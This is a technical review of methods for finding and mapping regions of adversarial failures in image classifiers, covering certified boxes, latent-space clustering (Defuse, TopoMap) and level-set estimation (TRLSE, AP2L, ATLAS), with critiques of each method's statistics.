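A proof can cover every image in a region, including those that sampling would miss. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) produce such proofs with a method called PARADE. It uses a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's scores over a set of inputs at once.

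1. PARADE attacks a test image many times within a small range and fits a box around the successful images. The box gives each pixel its own lowest and highest value.
2. The verifier calculates a linear function that is never above the margin anywhere in the box. If the lowest value of this function is positive, every image in the box is a failure and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, PARADE shrinks the box to raise that lowest value, while keeping the sum of the pixel ranges as large as possible. It then returns to the second step.

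The verifier's estimates become more accurate as the box shrinks. PARADE therefore removes only part of the shortfall in each round, which leaves a larger final box. Some pixels may end up with a single permitted value while others keep a wide range.

| Network | Largest change per pixel in the attacks | Boxes certified | Median number of images in a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.045 | 53 of 53 | 10¹²¹ |
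| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 32 of 32 | 10⁴⁹⁴ |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.05 | 28 of 29 | 10¹³⁷ |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.006 | 44 of 44 | 10⁴⁸⁶ |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 0.008 | 36 of 36 | 10⁵⁷³ |

These boxes are the clearest evidence of connectedness in pixel space. A box contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the proof covers every image on that line. At least on CIFAR-10, the changes are also small enough that the true label is hardly in doubt.

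These boxes contain many images but only a tiny fraction of those within the allowed change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a change of up to 0.008 allows about five of the 256 stored levels for each value. That makes roughly 10²¹⁴⁷ possible images around the original, of which a box of 10⁵⁷³ contains about one in 10¹⁵⁷⁴. The actual adversarial region may be far larger than the box, since the box has to fit inside it and the verifier is conservative.

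Dimitrov and colleagues also attacked a defence called randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies of it, much like Cao and Gong's region-based classification. The radius over which the smoothed network kept the wrong label was two to six times as large around the centre of a certified box as around an average single attack. The centres of the boxes therefore lie deeper inside the misclassified region than the points ordinary attacks find.

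A second experiment is closer to a search in latent space. Its coordinates were three or four settings, such as rotation angle, scale and shear, and each combination of settings produced an altered image. PARADE certified regions in 356 of 392 cases. The certified parts do not necessarily touch, because PARADE first cut each initial box in two and shrank the halves separately.

The same experiment showed a weakness of sampling. Dimitrov and colleagues used an earlier method to find 24 regions in which at least 90% of sampled images were failures. In the corner of each region nearest to the original image, they then sampled a small box with sides a tenth as long as the region's. Fewer than half of the samples were failures in 14 of the 24 corners, including nine with no failures at all. A region with a high overall failure rate can therefore contain a sizeable area that the classifier gets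 right. Certification avoids this problem, but the verifiers that Dimitrov and colleagues used could not handle networks as large as those trained on ImageNet.

### Dimension and volume across pixel space

Other recent work measures everything that a network assigns to a class, wherever it lies. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of all inputs to which a network gives one label with more than 90% confidence. They start from random noise and adjust it until the network reaches that confidence. Then they measure how widely the resulting images spread, using the participation ratio:

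(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances),

with one variance for each principal direction of the data. If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. Across 18 networks, those that better resisted attacks tended to have lower ratios, but even the most robust had a ratio of about 250. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions passes close to every image, so a small change to an image is enough to reach it.

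The ratio cannot show whether the set is connected, because a million separate points scattered evenly through pixel space would also have a ratio close to 3,072. The starting noise already varies in every direction, and if the network needs only a slight adjustment to become confident, the final images keep nearly all of that variation. Most of them also look like noise to a person and have no true label, so they show how far a decision region extends but not how far the failures do.

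*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* makes a related argument from volume. Ten labels divide pixel space, so each has a tenth of it on average. If every label has at least some fixed share, then in high dimensions most images lie close to a region with each label. This minimum share is an assumption, and an older result casts doubt on it. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave a network 10,000 images of random noise in the format of MNIST, it confidently labelled almost all as digits, but none as an 8. Their noise did not sample pixel space evenly, so it may have missed regions labelled 8, but the shares can evidently be very unequal.

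*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much of a space lies near a decision boundary. The method samples points uniformly from a chosen part of the space, attacks each one, and calculates the share of attacks that find the boundary within a set distance. An attack can miss a crossing within that distance, so the true share may be higher. A large share could come from one long boundary or from the edges of many small regions.

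### From one image to another

The directions, noise tests and certified boxes all describe the area around one image at a time. On CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by up to 0.008 moves an image by at most 0.44 in Euclidean distance, while Salvatore and colleagues' formula puts two random points in the same pixel space about 23 apart. A region can therefore be wide compared with the attack that found it and still cover very little of the distance between two images.

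Even for a linear classifier, the failures of different images may not be connected. If two different 4s are each altered just enough for the classifier to label them 9, every image on the straight line between them also gets the label 9, because both lie on the same side of a flat boundary. But the image halfway along the line is a blend of two differently shaped digits, and a person may no longer see a 4. The line would then stay within the decision region for 9 but leave the failure set. A different path could connect the two images within the failure set if it passed only through recognisable 4s that the classifier mislabels. Neither Tramèr and colleagues nor Dimitrov and colleagues looked for such paths.

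## Clusters of failures in latent space

Digits along a path between two failures in latent space change shape gradually, so the path usually avoids the unrecognisable blends found in pixel space. Researchers first used generators to find individual failures and later began to group them.

### Searches for single failures

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, looked for the misclassified image closest in latent space to a given test image. They trained a GAN with 64 latent dimensions on MNIST, along with an inverter, a network that maps an image back to a code. Their search drew 5,000 random codes within 0.01 of a test digit's code, decoded them and classified the resulting images. If every label matched the original prediction, the search moved out to the shell between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. At the first shell where any label changed, it returned the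 closest code with a changed label. A second version started with a wide range and narrowed it each time it found a changed label, which made it about four times faster.

Over 100 test digits, the average distance to the returned failure was 1.61 for LeNet and 1.24 for a less accurate random forest. Two random codes from the 64-dimensional prior lie about 11 apart, so the failures were fairly close. With shells 0.01 thick, the plain search has to classify about 800,000 images to reach a distance of 1.61. The reported distances are only upper bounds on the distance to the nearest failure, because random draws seldom point directly at it. If the boundary near the test digit were flat, the search would typically first hit a failure at about twice the distance of the nearest one. Zhao and colleagues kept one code per digit and discarded the rest, including any other failures in the last shell,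 so their results don't show how far the failures extend.

Song and colleagues started from random codes instead of test images and used the classifier's gradient. To make a 4 that the classifier labels 9, they draw a code z⁰ from the prior, set the generator's class to 4 and adjust the code to reduce

−log(probability of label 9) + λ · (average excess),

where a coordinate's excess is the amount by which it has moved more than ε from its value in z⁰. On MNIST, ε was 0.1. If the label 9 has not appeared after a few hundred steps, they start again from a new random code. For photographs, they added a third term that favours images in which an auxiliary classifier, trained with the generator, still recognises the intended class.

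The second term keeps the results varied. Song and colleagues warn that without it, the search might always end at the same image for each class. The spread of their failures through latent space therefore partly reflects the spread of the starting codes. Since the search restarts until it succeeds, the published success rates don't show how many starting codes had no failure nearby.

Song and colleagues explain why the search works by applying the linear argument to codes instead of pixels. They assume that a two-class classifier's score is roughly linear in the code. If so, the failures would be connected, because they would fill one side of a flat boundary. But Song and colleagues introduced this assumption as an idealisation and did not measure how linear the score is.

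They also attacked a digit classifier that its developers had trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust. Crowd workers confirmed the intended digit in 85.2% of the resulting images. Five other classifiers mislabelled only 4.9% to 22.9% of the confirmed images, so most of these failures were specific to the network under attack. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) later found that standard adversarial training quickly defends against this search. The generator stays fixed during the attack, so the search finds few new errors once a classifier learns to label the generator's images correctly.

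### Defuse

Slack and colleagues objected that such searches produce long lists of single failures, which a person has to check one by one and which give little general insight. Their method, Defuse, groups the failures before a person checks them. It uses a VAE with 10 latent dimensions for digits and 15 for German traffic signs.

1. The encoder turns every training image into a code.
2. Defuse adds a little random noise to the code, decodes the result and runs the classifier on it. For MNIST, it does this 500 times per training image. It keeps the codes whose images get a label different from that of the training image, up to 100 per image.
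3. It fits a Gaussian mixture to a random sample of 50,000 of these codes. The mixture treats the codes as draws from several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, spread and weight. A Dirichlet-process prior lets the data determine how many clouds are needed, here up to 100. Defuse drops any cloud with less than 1% of the total weight.
4. It draws ten new codes from each remaining cloud and decodes them, and five people label each image. If the majority label differs from the classifier's on more than half of the ten images, the cluster counts as a misclassification region and gets a single correct label.

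| Data | Clusters before labelling | Misclassification regions | Classifier's accuracy on new images from these regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 44 | 19 | 29.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 32 | 6 | 31.2% |
| German traffic signs | 38 | 8 | 27.8% |

The same classifiers were 93% to 99% accurate on ordinary test images. Many of the regions have a recognisable theme, such as thin 6s that the classifier labels as 1s, or a style of 50 km/h sign that it labels as 80 km/h. Slack and colleagues then used the regions to repair the classifiers.

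They give two definitions of a misclassification region. Under the strict one, a region is the set of all misclassified images whose codes lie within a distance ε of some point z′. As written, any ball in latent space defines such a region, even if it contains only two failures at opposite ends. In practice they use the relaxed definition, a ball in which the share of failures exceeds a threshold ρ, which they set to 0.5.

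The relaxed definition depends heavily on the radius ε. By continuity, every clear failure has a small ball of failures around it, so it meets the definition for any threshold below 1 if ε is small enough. A misclassification region is therefore informative only if it has an appreciable size. In Slack and colleagues' method, the fitted clouds determine the size of the regions, with no chosen radius, and the people labelling them see only samples from the clouds.

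Those samples come from the middle of each cloud, because Slack and colleagues reduced the cloud's variance before sampling so that all the images from a cluster would show the same class. They reduced it to half its fitted value for MNIST and to 1% for the other two datasets. A cloud with 1% of the variance is a tenth as wide, and in 10 dimensions it has one ten-billionth of the volume, so the results for house numbers and traffic signs cover only a tiny core of each cloud. Even there, the classifier got about three images in ten right, so the boundary between failures and correct answers seems to run through at least some of the cores. For MNIST, the sampled part has about 1/32 of the cloud's volume, which makes the 19 digit regions the best evidence that the failures are dense over some distance.

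Ten images are also a small sample, so six failures out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate between about 26% and 88%. The accuracies in the table are more reliable because they come from 256 new images per region, although all the images in a region share the one label that people gave it.

More than half of the MNIST clusters, and about four fifths of the others, did not pass the labelling step. Every code used to form these clusters had produced an image that the classifier labelled differently from its training image, but people did not contradict the classifier on at least half of the new samples. Either the noise had changed the digit or sign, or the failures were mixed with codes that the classifier gets right. The counts don't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that a cluster of apparent failures can easily have a centre where at least half of the images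 aren't failures.

The search itself can produce clusters, because it samples only near the codes of training images. For MNIST, Slack and colleagues draw the noise for each coordinate from a Beta(50, 50) distribution, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Taken literally, their pseudocode shifts every code by about 1.6 in the same direction and scatters the copies by about 0.16. They may have centred the noise in practice, since they describe it as small. Either way, two copies of the same training image typically end up 0.22 apart, compared with about 4.5 for two random codes from a 10-dimensional prior.

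A single awkward training image can therefore contribute a tight clump of up to 100 failures. The weight limit gives some protection, because 1% of 50,000 codes is 500, so an MNIST cluster needs failures from at least about five training images. But handwritten digits already form groups of similar style in latent space, and a search that stays close to them will also find failures in groups.

The number of clusters also depends on the shape of the Gaussians in the mixture. A Gaussian cannot bend, so if the failures filled one long, curved tube, the mixture would split it into several clusters. It could also merge two separate components that have a thin layer of correctly classified codes between them. The 19 regions found for MNIST could therefore correspond to more or fewer than 19 connected components.

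Slack and colleagues also plot the codes of 10,000 training digits and 516 failures with t-SNE, as evidence that misclassification regions exist. The failures appear in several dense patches. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that t-SNE recovers clusters when they are well separated, but clusters in a plot do not always correspond to clusters in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which two obvious clusters appear in the plot although the original points are all nearly the same distance apart. It also proves that t-SNE cannot place a point far from all the others.

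Slack and colleagues also removed outlying failures from the plot for clarity, so isolated failures were unlikely to appear in it. A t-SNE plot can hide strong clusters too, as Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) found with real datasets in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*. Defuse clusters the original codes, so these problems affect the plot but not the 19 regions.

### A gradient search and a planted fault

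Speth and colleagues replaced the small random changes with a directed search. They used a conditional variational autoencoder, whose decoder takes a class as well as a code. For traffic signs, the code has 16 dimensions.

Each search starts from a code drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 in every coordinate. It takes 20 steps of 0.05 per coordinate in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, keeping every coordinate within 0.5 of its starting value. The final image counts as a failure if the classifier's label differs from the class given to the decoder.

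| Classifier | Failures among random codes | Failures after the search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| MNIST, SpinalNet | 0.3% | 23.9% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 7.8% | 75.9% |
| Traffic signs, spatial transformer | 1.7% | 44.2% |

The middle column estimates the share of the starting box that failures fill, and the last column gives the share of starting codes from which the search reaches a failure. For the convolutional traffic-sign classifier, failures fill about a thirteenth of the box, but the search reaches one from three quarters of the starting codes. Success rates differ greatly between signs, at 99.9% for "bicycles crossing" and 2.6% for "no entry".

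Speth and colleagues also started searches from the centre of the latent space, where every coordinate is zero. The classifier labelled the central image correctly for all 43 signs. Their failure rates imply that the search found a failure for 14 signs when it could move each coordinate by up to 0.25, for 28 signs at 0.5 and for 37 signs at 1.0. Failures therefore occur near the most typical codes as well as far from the centre. As in pixel space, though, failures could be near most codes whether they form one large region or many small ones.

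Speth and colleagues grouped the failures by applying HDBSCAN to the codes of images for which the classifier gave the intended class a low probability. HDBSCAN joins codes that lie close together in dense areas and treats isolated codes as noise. The clusters can have any shape, so a curved tube of failures could form one cluster, which a single Gaussian could not represent. This makes the method closer to a test of connectedness.

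But HDBSCAN measures the density of search results, not of failures. The search moves codes downhill from a wide area, so they may gather in a few places even where failures are spread evenly. Gaps between clusters may also be places with many failures where few searches stopped. The number of clusters also depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size. Since the decoder can make an image from any code, Speth and colleagues could have classified the codes between two members of a cluster to see whether the failures continue, but they did not report doing so.

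They did check whether the clusters can reveal a known fault. Before training a second traffic-sign classifier, they gave wrong labels to images with a bright background, measured by summing the brightness of a border 12 pixels wide. Above a threshold, the probability of a wrong label rose steadily with brightness until it reached 1. In the version for the clustering test, about 10% of the training images were above the threshold. Validation accuracy fell from 98.5% to 86.9%.

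To locate the fault in latent space, Speth and colleagues drew random codes, kept those that decoded to images above the brightness threshold, and used the average of these codes as the fault's reference point. They then ran the search and the clustering on both classifiers for the "no passing" sign, and measured the distance from each cluster's centre to the reference point as the largest difference in any one coordinate.

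The clean classifier had three clusters of failures, each more than 1.09 away. The faulty classifier had a cluster of 385 failures only 0.41 away, and its centre decoded to a sign with bright surroundings. Speth and colleagues found similar results on MNIST, where the planted fault affected digits with thick strokes.

This is the best evidence that a cluster of latent failures can correspond to a real defect, because the right answer was known in advance. However, some of the difference between the distances of 0.41 and 1.09 could come from the size of the clusters. Speth and colleagues averaged many codes to get the reference point, which pulls most coordinates towards zero. The centre of any large, diffuse cluster is also an average, so it also ends up near the middle. For comparison, the largest coordinate of a single random code from the starting box is about 0.94 on average. The bright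 image at the centre of the cluster is a useful second check, since a cluster that was merely diffuse would not be expected to have one.

The planted fault was also an easy case. Speth and colleagues chose brightness and stroke thickness because they had already seen clusters with these features in the original classifiers, and because the autoencoder had learned to represent them. If brightness changes smoothly with the code, the images above a brightness threshold are likely to fill one broad area of latent space. The test shows that the method can find such an area if one exists, but not whether failures left by ordinary training form areas like this.

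A separate comparison suggests that the search improves only modestly on random sampling when the fault is this broad. Speth and colleagues generated 2,000 "no passing" signs for a classifier with 30% of its training images affected. About 1,000 of the signs matched the fault pattern with random codes alone, and about 1,200 matched it after the search.

### A map of test images without a generator

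De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2026), in *TOPOMAP*, cluster existing test inputs by their features before checking where a model fails, so the search for failures cannot create the clusters. Their method, TopoMap, also works for data such as speech and news articles.

TopoMap compresses each input into a shorter list of numbers and then clusters these lists. De Vita and colleagues try many combinations of compression and clustering methods. For each, they train a neural network to predict an input's cluster from the original data. They choose the combination whose network is most accurate on the two clusters that are hardest to tell apart. For MNIST, they chose a linear compression from 784 pixels to 86 numbers, followed by K-means, which places a chosen number of cluster centres, here 90, and assigns each input to the nearest one. The network distinguished the hardest pair of clusters with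 94.1% accuracy.

De Vita and colleagues then asked people to sort images from pairs of clusters. On MNIST, people did better on the pairs where the network also did better, with a correlation of 0.74. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was only 0.35 and not statistically significant. The digit clusters therefore seem to reflect features that people can see, such as slant and boldness.

High accuracy does not show that the clusters have gaps between them. K-means always divides the data into the requested number of clusters, even if the points are spread evenly. Its boundaries are flat, and after a linear compression they are flat in pixel space too, so a network can learn them easily whether or not the data thin out there. The silhouette score compares an input's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. It runs from −1 to 1 and was only 0.065 for the MNIST map.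 De Vita and colleagues distrust such scores because they assume clusters without dents or holes, but K-means produces clusters of that shape. The 90 clusters look more like divisions of a continuous spread of points than like separate groups.

De Vita and colleagues tested whether failures concentrate in some of these clusters by using mutants, which are copies of a model trained with a deliberate mistake, such as a bad learning rate or mislabelled data. They trained each model and mutant 20 times and counted a mutant as exposed if it performed significantly worse than the original. A contributor is a test input that the mutant gets wrong more often than the original does. They started with the cluster that had the largest share of contributors and added clusters until the selected inputs exposed the mutant.

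Across six datasets, the selected clusters contained about 9% of the test inputs on average. Random selections of the same size exposed the mutants 65% of the time. TopoMap's rate of 100% was guaranteed, because De Vita and colleagues kept adding clusters until the mutant was exposed. On MNIST, 2.5% of the test digits were enough to expose the mutant, and 25% of the selected digits were contributors, compared with 8.5% in random selections.

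Random selection is a weak standard of comparison here, because De Vita and colleagues ranked the clusters after they knew where the contributors were. Even if the 10,000 test digits were divided into 90 groups at random, some groups would have more contributors than others. For MNIST mutants with a changed loss function, an average of 2.8% of the digits were contributors. At that rate, a random group of 111 digits has about three contributors, but the best of 90 such groups would probably have about eight, or 7%. TopoMap's selections for these mutants averaged 15%. By this estimate, about a third of the gain over random selection comes from picking the best groups afterwards, and the rest suggests that the failures concentrate among digits with similar features.

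The same clusters helped expose many different faults. On MNIST, the most frequently selected cluster helped expose 68% of the mutants. De Vita and colleagues conclude that some regions consistently reveal faults. They also point out that some inputs are harder to learn than others, so a weakened classifier may fail on the same difficult digits whatever the mistake in its training. In that case, the cluster reflects a difficult style of handwriting more than any particular defect.

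De Vita and colleagues also compared TopoMap with DeepHyperion, an earlier method that arranges inputs in a grid of features chosen by people. When they counted clusters separately for each digit on MNIST, TopoMap's selections contained a larger share of contributors than DeepHyperion's (96% against 88%). But when they tested how well the methods separated the ordinary errors of six digit-recognition classifiers from correct answers, TopoMap did better on three and DeepHyperion on the other three.

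De Vita and colleagues measured this separation by Gini impurity, which is 0 when every cluster contains only errors or only correct answers. TopoMap's values for errors ranged from 0.025 to 0.135, and they take such low values as a sign of effective separation. However, impurity is also low when errors are rare. If a classifier got 1% of the digits wrong in every cluster, the impurity would be only 0.02, even though the errors were not concentrated in any cluster.

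The clusters contain a fixed set of test images. Without a generator, there are no images between any two of these to classify, so TopoMap cannot show whether two misclassified digits in the same cluster are connected.

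## Mapping a failure region by level-set estimation

Slack et al. and Speth et al. collected failures first and grouped them afterwards, so the groups partly reflect where they searched. Level-set estimation instead chooses each query to improve a map of where failures begin and end. In the digit example, the unknown function is the margin M(z) and the threshold is zero. The method produces a statistical model that predicts whether the attack would succeed at any given code.

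### Why the highest margin is the wrong goal

Suppose a latent space has one coordinate, from 0 to 10. The margin is positive between 1 and 2, where its maximum value is 5, and between 6 and 9, where it never exceeds 1. If a search for the highest margin gets close to the first peak, it will use its remaining queries there to raise the best result from 4.9 to 5.0. It may never find the second interval, which is three times as wide.

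Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, rejected searching around a local optimum because several disjoint regions may lie above the threshold. They also considered it wasteful to learn the whole function. For example, between 3 and 5 the margin might be −4 or −9, but the attack fails either way.

The usual model for this task is a Gaussian process, which gives both a prediction and an uncertainty at every code. Before any queries, it assumes that the margin at each code comes from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and that the margins at nearby codes are strongly correlated. Suppose a query then returns a margin of y. At another code, whose margin has correlation r with the first, the model predicts

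μ = m + r(y − m), with standard deviation σ = s√(1 − r²).

With m = −4, s = 3 and y = 2, a nearby code with r = 0.8 gets a prediction of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 1.8, which gives it a 67% chance of being a failure. A distant code with r = 0.1 gets a prediction of −3.4 with a standard deviation of 3.0, almost the same as before the query. With many queries, the calculation uses matrices but works the same way. Such a model is called a surrogate because it stands in for the real function between queries.

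Bryan and colleagues compared several rules for choosing the next query. Their "straddle" rule picks the code with the highest value of

1.96σ − |μ − t|,

where t is the threshold. The first term is large where the model is uncertain, and the second subtracts the distance between the prediction and the threshold. In the example, the nearby code scores 2.7 and the distant one 2.5. A code right beside the query, with r = 0.99, scores −1.1. A negative score means that the threshold lies outside the model's 95% interval, so the model is already fairly sure which side the code is on.

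They tested the rules on a function of two variables whose boundary falls into several small pieces. To classify 99% of test points correctly, random selection needed 617 queries on average and the straddle rule needed 106. Querying wherever the uncertainty was greatest took 207. Querying wherever the predicted side of the boundary was most doubtful never reached 99%, because that rule keeps returning to the first stretch of boundary it finds. With four variables and a target of 95%, random selection needed about 6,250 queries and the straddle rule about 1,270.

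Bryan and colleagues noted that the rule samples the edges of the search space too often, because uncertainty is highest there, with fewer neighbouring queries. The region within 5% of the side length from an edge makes up 19% of a square but 99.997% of a 100-dimensional cube.

### Two predecessors: TRLSE and AP2L

*High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (Ngo et al., 2026) limits this over-exploration by searching inside small boxes called trust regions. The idea comes from optimisation, where a box is centred on the best point so far and grows when the search improves on that point. Level-set estimation has no best point, so Ngo and colleagues needed another way to place and resize the boxes.

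Their method, TRLSE, fits one Gaussian process to all queries and a separate one for each box. In every round, it moves each box to the point inside it where the local prediction is closest to the threshold, then estimates the lowest and highest plausible values in the box. If the threshold is midway between these values, the box's volume grows by a factor of about 1.8, up to a set maximum. If the threshold is at either value, the volume shrinks to less than a third.

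TRLSE discards a box once its volume falls below half its starting value. It places a new box where the global model's straddle score is highest outside the existing boxes. It makes the next ordinary query at the point with the highest straddle score inside any box.

Ngo and colleagues proved a guarantee for points outside the boxes, which make up nearly all of the space in high dimensions. With a chosen probability, such a point is either on the predicted side of the threshold or on the wrong side by at most ε. After TRLSE has started N boxes, ε is roughly proportional to √(γ/N), where γ is the most that N queries can reveal about the function. The proof assumes that the function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. Known upper bounds on γ rise steeply with the dimension, so after a few hundred queries ε may still be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

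TRLSE had the highest average F1 score on six of eight test problems, which ranged from 10 to 1,000 dimensions. Precision is the share of points labelled as targets that are true targets, and recall is the share of true targets that the model labels as targets. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

In most of these problems, the target set filled about 20% of the space, far more than a classifier's failures usually fill. In the one problem with a rare target set (3.3% of the space), the plain straddle rule did better than TRLSE. On a 1,000-dimensional function, TRLSE reached an F1 of 0.42, compared with the 0.33 that labelling every point a target would have given.

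Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, wanted a guarantee that would hold for any kind of surrogate. They mapped the states from which a simulated racing drone can overtake another drone and reach a gate safely. They used a neural network for the first guess, and each query ran the simulation from one state.

The AP2L method starts from a large pool of states whose outcomes are unknown. It scores each state by how likely the current model is to be wrong there, with the highest scores near the predicted boundary. AP2L compares these scores with the model's actual errors on about 100 separate states with known outcomes, then raises the scores until they are rarely too low, a technique called conformal prediction. It next queries the state with the highest adjusted score, and stops when all remaining scores are low.

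With about 90% confidence, this limits the share of all states that the final model puts on the wrong side of the boundary. The limit was about 10% in two-dimensional slices of the drone problem, 17% in three dimensions and 21% in four. These limits are too loose for rare failures. If failures fill 5% of the space, a model that predicts no failures anywhere is wrong on only 5% of it, which is within all of these limits.

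### How ATLAS chooses its queries

Gibson and colleagues built on both methods in ATLAS, which they designed for classifiers. They wanted both a surrogate that predicts which codes are failures and a varied collection of actual failures. Queries near the boundary improve the surrogate but leave the interior of a failure region almost unexplored. ATLAS therefore uses two kinds of trust region.

1. Before the search, ATLAS queries codes drawn uniformly from the whole box and sets the results aside. In the benchmark experiments there were 112.
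2. It fits a Gaussian process to all its other queries so far. This is the global surrogate.
3. It calculates the surrogate's error at each of the 112 codes and fits a second Gaussian process, the residual model, to these errors. Subtracting the predicted error from the global surrogate gives the corrected prediction.
4. It places two boundary regions and two saturation regions, all cubes of the same fixed size. Boundary regions go where the score is probably near the threshold, and saturation regions where it is probably above.
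5. In each region, it fits a local model and queries the most useful code.
6. It adds the results to its data and returns to step 2 until it has used up its budget.

AP2L corrects only the score used to select queries, whereas the third step of ATLAS corrects the surrogate's predictions. Suppose the global surrogate predicts a margin of 1.0 at a held-out code where the true margin is −2.0. ATLAS lowers the surrogate's predictions around that code by up to about 3.0, the size of the error, and uses the lower values to choose every later query. The local models change too often for ATLAS to collect a new held-out set each time, so it corrects them by predicting each of their data points from the others, which requires no extra queries.

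Two formulas determine where the regions go:

boundary score = cβσ − |μ|

saturation score = βσ + βσP(1 − P) + wP

- μ is the corrected prediction at the code, measured from the threshold, and σ is its standard deviation.
- P is the model's probability that the code is a target, which equals Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
- β is 1.96 in the experiments, as in the straddle rule.
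- c sets how much uncertainty counts in the boundary score. With c = 1, this is the straddle rule.
- w sets how much the probability of success counts in the saturation score.

The middle term of the saturation score gives a small bonus to uncertain codes, those with P near one half. Both scores also include a term that favours codes far from the centres ATLAS has already chosen in the same round.

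As an example with invented numbers, take c = 2 and w = 40, ignore the distance term, and compare four codes for a 4 that should be labelled 9:

| Code | μ | σ | P | Boundary score | Saturation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, close to the boundary | −0.5 | 2 | 0.40 | 7.3 | 20.9 |
| B, probably a failure | 5 | 2 | 0.99 | 2.8 | 43.7 |
| C, almost certainly correct | −6 | 1 | 0.00 | −2.1 | 2.0 |
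| D, in a little-explored area | −4 | 3 | 0.09 | 7.8 | 10.0 |

ATLAS would centre a saturation region on B and a boundary region on D. The original straddle rule would have scored A above D, 3.4 to 1.9. Doubling the weight on uncertainty makes the boundary search more exploratory.

ATLAS uses similar scores to pick the query inside each region. In a boundary region, it averages a code's uncertainty and its closeness to the threshold. In a saturation region, it ranks codes by βσ + wP.

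In that ranking, P is a probability, while σ is in the units of the score, which may run into the millions. If w is too small, the uncertainty term outweighs P and the saturation regions are no longer directed toward likely targets. Gibson and colleagues therefore mostly set w separately for each benchmark, with values from 40 to 5 million. To choose w for a new classifier, a tester would need at least a rough idea of the scale of its margins.

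The trust regions are also less local than their name implies. In the 50-dimensional experiments, each cube had 10% of the total volume, so its sides were 95% as long as those of the whole space. In 100 dimensions, each cube's sides were half the length of the space's sides, so it had less than one part in 10³⁰ of the volume.

### Results on functions with known answers

A classifier's true failure set is unknown, so Gibson and colleagues first tested ATLAS on three standard mathematical functions. Ackley's function has a deep hole in a rippled plain, Rastrigin's is a bowl covered with evenly spaced dips, and Rosenbrock's has a long, curved valley. The researchers turned the functions upside down so that low points became high scores, and set the threshold so that 5% of the volume lay above it.

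They ran each method 30 times in 10, 50 and 100 dimensions. ATLAS had 650 queries, including the 112 for calibration. TRLSE had 650, and AP2L had 650 plus another 112 for its own calibration. The test set contained a million points, 50,000 of them drawn from the target set. These are the averages at 100 dimensions:

| Function | AP2L: F1 | AP2L: recall | TRLSE: F1 | TRLSE: recall | ATLAS: F1 | ATLAS: recall |
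|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 0.002 | 0.1% | 0.182 | 10.3% | 0.307 | 20.8% |
| Rastrigin | 0.227 | 14.9% | 0.000 | 0.0% | 0.273 | 18.7% |
| Rosenbrock | 0.006 | 3.6% | 0.000 | 0.0% | 0.461 | 41.0% |

ATLAS did best on all three functions, but it missed between 59% and 81% of the target points, and 39% to 47% of the points it labelled as targets were not targets. For comparison, a model that labelled everything a target would have an F1 of about 0.1 if 5% of the test points were targets. At 10 dimensions, ATLAS's recall was between 51% and 79%, and TRLSE had a slightly higher F1 on Ackley's function.

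TRLSE scored zero even though 47% of its queries on Rastrigin's function and 66% on Rosenbrock's landed in the target set. Its final model labelled no test point as a target, probably because a Gaussian process falls back to its average prediction far from its data. In 100 dimensions, almost every test point is far from all 650 queries, so a model whose average is below the threshold will predict no targets there.

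Ranking methods by hits can therefore give a different result from ranking them by how well they map the region. Gibson and colleagues report hits as a share of the queries left after calibration. On Rastrigin's function, ATLAS has the higher share, 50% against TRLSE's 47%, but TRLSE found more targets in total, about 306 against about 269. On Rosenbrock's function, TRLSE found about 431 targets and ATLAS about 256.

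AP2L's average recall of 3.6% on Rosenbrock's function is also misleading, because the standard deviation over the 30 runs was 18 percentage points. These figures would result if one run labelled nearly everything a target and the other 29 labelled almost nothing as one.

The comparison also isn't quite even, because Gibson and colleagues tuned ATLAS's weights for the benchmarks and left the other two methods at their published settings. Deglurkar and colleagues had tested AP2L only in two to four dimensions, starting from a trained network's estimate.

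To check the effect of tuning, Gibson and colleagues repeated the tests with the default weights, c = 2 and w = 40, throughout. ATLAS still had the highest recall in eight of the nine settings. The exception was Rastrigin's function in 100 dimensions, where its recall fell from 18.7% to 3.5%, well below AP2L's. But on Rosenbrock's function in 50 dimensions, the default weights raised its recall from 19% to 44%. It seems hard to know in advance which weights a new problem needs.

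### What calibration and the two region types contribute

Gibson and colleagues varied the number of held-out codes while keeping the total at 650 queries. In 100 dimensions, the first 50 made a large difference:

| Function | F1 with no calibration | F1 with 50 held-out points | F1 with 375 held-out points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 0.163 | 0.322 | 0.029 |
| Rastrigin | 0.003 | 0.288 | 0.214 |
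| Rosenbrock | 0.100 | 0.457 | 0.423 |

Without calibration, the model missed more than 90% of the target set, though the few points it labelled as targets were mostly correct. Calibration helped less in low dimensions, and it slightly reduced F1 on Rosenbrock's function in 10 dimensions. Using more than half the budget for calibration left too few queries for the search.

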